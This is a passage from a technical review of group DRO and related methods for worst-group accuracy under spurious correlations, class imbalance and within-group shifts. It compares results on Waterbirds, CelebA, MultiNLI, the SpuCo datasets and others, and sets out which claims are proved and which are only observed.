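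With attribute labels, group DRO beat ERM by 3 to 26 points on the six datasets where training included every attribute value. It gained 9.2 points on MultiNLI and 5.5 on MIMIC-CXR, which have only attribute imbalance. Group DRO's failure on these datasets in the main comparison therefore came from the missing labels, not from the type of shift. On the two datasets with unseen attributes, labels didn't help it beat ERM by more than 0.2 points. (ImageNetBG has no labels for its backgrounds, so its groups are simply the classes.)

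Group DRO beat group balancing only on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR. This gives some support to Idrissi and colleagues' conjecture that group DRO has an advantage when the spurious correlation is weak. MultiNLI scores 0.04 and MIMIC-CXR 0.01, compared with 0.67 for Waterbirds, on a scale from 0 (attribute and label are unrelated) to 1 (they match perfectly). But group balancing did better on CivilComments, where the correlation is also weak (0.02).

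Two medical datasets are missing from the table because their published figures conflict. On MIMICNotes, for example, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 80.4% without attribute labels and 18.7% with them, although ERM training doesn't use the labels.

The type of shift also affects which part of a network needs correcting. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues balanced the data only for the final classifier, worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance, but did not rise under attribute imbalance. Balancing the data only for the earlier layers raised it by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and did not help under the other shifts. Neither change helped under attribute generalization. These differences may help explain why last-layer retraining did well on Waterbirds but fell behind group DRO on MultiNLI.

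### Model selection and other measures

Choosing a stopping point by worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy only 2.4 points below the best that the same training runs could have achieved, averaged over the 12 datasets. Choosing by average accuracy gave an average shortfall of 10.2 points, and the shortfall on CheXpert was 30.9 points. Worst-class accuracy was the best of the 14 selection rules on ten datasets, but it fell 5 to 7 points short of the best achievable result on CelebA, NICO++ and a set of X-rays from two hospital systems.

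Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on group-balanced data, but lower precision in the worst class and poorer calibration. The usual measure of calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The table gives results in percent for ERM and group DRO, both with attribute labels.

| Dataset | Precision in the worst class: ERM | Group DRO | Calibration error: ERM | Group DRO |
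|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 76.4 | 61.5 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| CivilComments | 57.8 | 49.6 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| MultiNLI | 76.0 | 74.7 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 71.1 | 68.7 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Waterbirds | 60.7 | 70.9 | 12.9 | 9.1 |

These results show that group DRO can distort a deep network's predicted probabilities. Waterbirds is the exception, probably because its test set has a different mix of groups from its training set. ERM learns probabilities that suit the training mix, so they are inaccurate on a balanced test set. On CelebA, where the training and test mixes are similar, ERM's probabilities remain accurate but group DRO's do not.

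### Pretraining and unseen attributes

Pretraining sometimes helped where the guarantee does not apply. A vision transformer pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned with ERM had 20.0% accuracy on the worst group in NICO++. Its accuracy was 48.0% with 14 million pretraining images and 50.0% with 3.6 billion Instagram images. These figures are noisy because each group has only about 50 test images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with the same three pretraining sets rose from 51.2% to 69.9% and then to 82.7%.

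A large pretraining dataset was not enough by itself. CLIP's transformer of the same size, pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, scored only 40.4% on Waterbirds. These tests covered ERM, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining, so they don't show whether group DRO would improve results after such pretraining.

### More groups, more classes and slower spurious features

Waterbirds and CelebA each have only two classes and four groups. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested harder cases in a benchmark called SpuCo, training over 5,000 models with ERM and eight methods for improving worst-group accuracy. They created two new datasets, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun. SpuCoAnimals has four classes (waterbirds, landbirds, small dogs and big dogs), each with a typical background. SpuCoSun's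 classes are four kinds of scene, each typically containing one category of object, such as sports equipment in recreational scenes. They generated the objects with an image model. The usual category appears in 98.5% of a class's training images and each of the other three in 0.5%.

The experiments on the new datasets started from a ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP. Every method was tuned with group-labeled validation data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

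| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Worst group: ERM | Group balancing | Group DRO | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 85.7 | 94.3 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 78.7 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 91.4 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8 | 82.7 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0 | 69.9 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 78.2 |

Group DRO gained 22 to 36 points over ERM on the three harder datasets, so CLIP pretraining did not remove the need for a correction. But sampling equal numbers from each group did even better. Joshi and colleagues write that balancing won on every dataset, although their own figures put group DRO slightly ahead on CelebA. (Balancing also has the same worst-group and average accuracy on both new datasets, which may be a copying error.)

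Group DRO may have trouble with many groups because its weights keep changing. On SpuCoSun, minority groups of equal size within the same class ended up with very different weights, which may have caused the network to overfit one of them. This cannot happen with four groups and two classes, because each class has only one minority group.

They also report that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over the methods, grows almost linearly with the number of groups. The pattern is weaker for group DRO alone, whose gap was 8.6 and 2.0 points on the datasets with four groups, 13.8 and 8.0 on those with eight, and 12.7 on the one with sixteen. Part of any such increase comes from taking the minimum over more groups. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, so if a model were 75% accurate on all 16 groups, its measured worst-group accuracy would be about 5 points too low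 on average. The datasets differ in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that a controlled comparison is impossible.

Average accuracy can fall much more here than on the older benchmarks. Group DRO lowered it from 96.0% to 78.2% on SpuCoSun. The researchers attribute such losses to the number of classes, since a model with more classes needs minority examples that represent each class well. But SpuCoSun and SpuCoAnimals both have four classes, and average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on SpuCoAnimals.

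A second version of SpuCoSun uses less varied objects to test how the speed of learning matters. For example, the sports equipment is always a golf ball, instead of a golf ball, basketball or tennis ball. Networks learn this simpler, "fast" feature earlier than the original "slow" one. Group DRO had almost the same worst-group accuracy with the slow and fast features, at 65.5% and 64.7%. Two methods that infer groups did worse with the slow feature. Just Train Twice dropped from 63.5% to 55.8%, and SPARE, which clusters the network's early outputs, dropped from 66.3% to 62.2%. Both assume that a network relies almost entirely on the spurious feature early in training. If the network also uses relevant features by then, its mistakes no longer identify the rare groups. A third method that infers groups, EIIL, scored slightly higher with the slow feature.

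Tuning mattered even more than in the earlier comparisons. Within the recommended ranges, the worst settings reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best ones. UrbanCars has several spurious features at once, and in the original UrbanCars experiments, correcting for one often made another worse. Careful model selection raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 23%, so poor settings explain part of that earlier failure.

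### Shifts inside a group

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, from 2025, extends group DRO to shifts within groups by enlarging the uncertainty set so that the examples in each group can also move. Write z(x) for the features of x in the network's second-to-last layer. Training solves

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\!\left[ \max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \epsilon_g} \ell(\theta; z', y) \right], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

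where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. At each step, the algorithm moves an example's features in the direction that increases its loss, up to the distance ε_g, while keeping its label. It then updates the group weights as group DRO does, and finally the model. On Waterbirds, the permitted distance for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With two classes and a final layer with weights w, the movement lowers an example's margin by ε_g‖w‖, so the method pushes for wider margins in small groups.

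This set includes examples that differ from the training data, which a divergence ball does not, but its guarantee covers only shifts that keep the features within the chosen distance. The developers chose ε without using shifted test data. They sorted each group's examples by their features, held out the 20% at either end, and picked the ε that gave the best minority-group accuracy on the held-out examples.

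For testing, they changed the minority group in three datasets:

- In Colored MNIST, the red digits from 5 to 9 are upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in testing.
- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in testing.
- In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training, and all of them wear glasses in testing.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three runs for the shifted data. LISA mixes pairs of training examples, and PDE starts with a small balanced dataset and gradually adds the rest.

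| Method | Colored MNIST: original | Shifted | CelebA: original | Shifted | Waterbirds: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 89.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 91.7 ± 0.3 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 42.9 ± 10.0 | 89.3 | 60.6 ± 1.1 | 79.1 ± 1.8 |
| Last-layer retraining on training data | 59.8 | 28.0 ± 4.9 | 80.7 | 50.3 ± 3.5 | 89.2 ± 1.5 |
| PDE | 72.6 | 65.3 ± 11.1 | 91.0 | 56.3 ± 11.2 | 84.4 ± 4.6 |
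| Hierarchical method | 73.6 | 71.8 ± 2.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 ± 2.0 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |

The clearest result is on CelebA, where group DRO lost almost 30 points after the shift. The hierarchical method lost 18 and finished 12 points ahead of group DRO, though its average accuracy was about 1 point lower. The drops are approximate because some of the original scores come from earlier papers. On Waterbirds, the change of species lowered scores only slightly. With corrected labels, group DRO fell from 94.1% to 91.7% and the hierarchical method from 95.1% to 93.7%. On Colored MNIST, results varied too much between runs to establish that the hierarchical method beats group DRO.

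The comparison on shifted data doesn't include ERM, so we can't tell from it how much of group DRO's usual advantage over ERM remains. Group DRO's 59.8% on the shifted CelebA data is still higher than ERM's 47.7% on the original data. The hierarchical method's theorem doesn't establish that glasses move a face's features by less than ε_g, so the method's success with glasses is an experimental result.

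### Proof and evidence for each shift

The table separates what the theorems prove from what the experiments found. Its last column lists comparisons missing from these studies.

| Shift | Proved | Observed | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups in new proportions, as when a spurious correlation disappears | Expected loss is at most the worst group's true loss | With group labels, group DRO usually beats ERM in the worst group; balancing often does as well | Fixed weights between the natural and balanced proportions |
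| Rare attribute values become common | The same bound, if the groups record the attribute | Gains of 5 to 9 points with labels on two datasets, none without | Whether group DRO's lead over balancing recurs on other datasets with this shift |
| New class proportions | The same bound, with classes as groups | Group DRO and class resampling do about equally well | Whether correcting the probabilities afterwards restores calibration |
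| Attribute values or domains absent from training | No useful bound in general | No consistent gain over ERM; more pretraining data sometimes helps | Group DRO after pretraining on billions of images |
| A known group changes internally | No bound for group DRO; a bound within distance ε_g for the hierarchical method | Large losses on CelebA, which the hierarchical method reduces | ERM and group balancing on the same shifted data; shifts within groups of text |
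| The same inputs receive new labels | A bound only if new group proportions explain the change | Robust methods do no better than ordinary ones on tabular data | Changes over time in what readers consider toxic |
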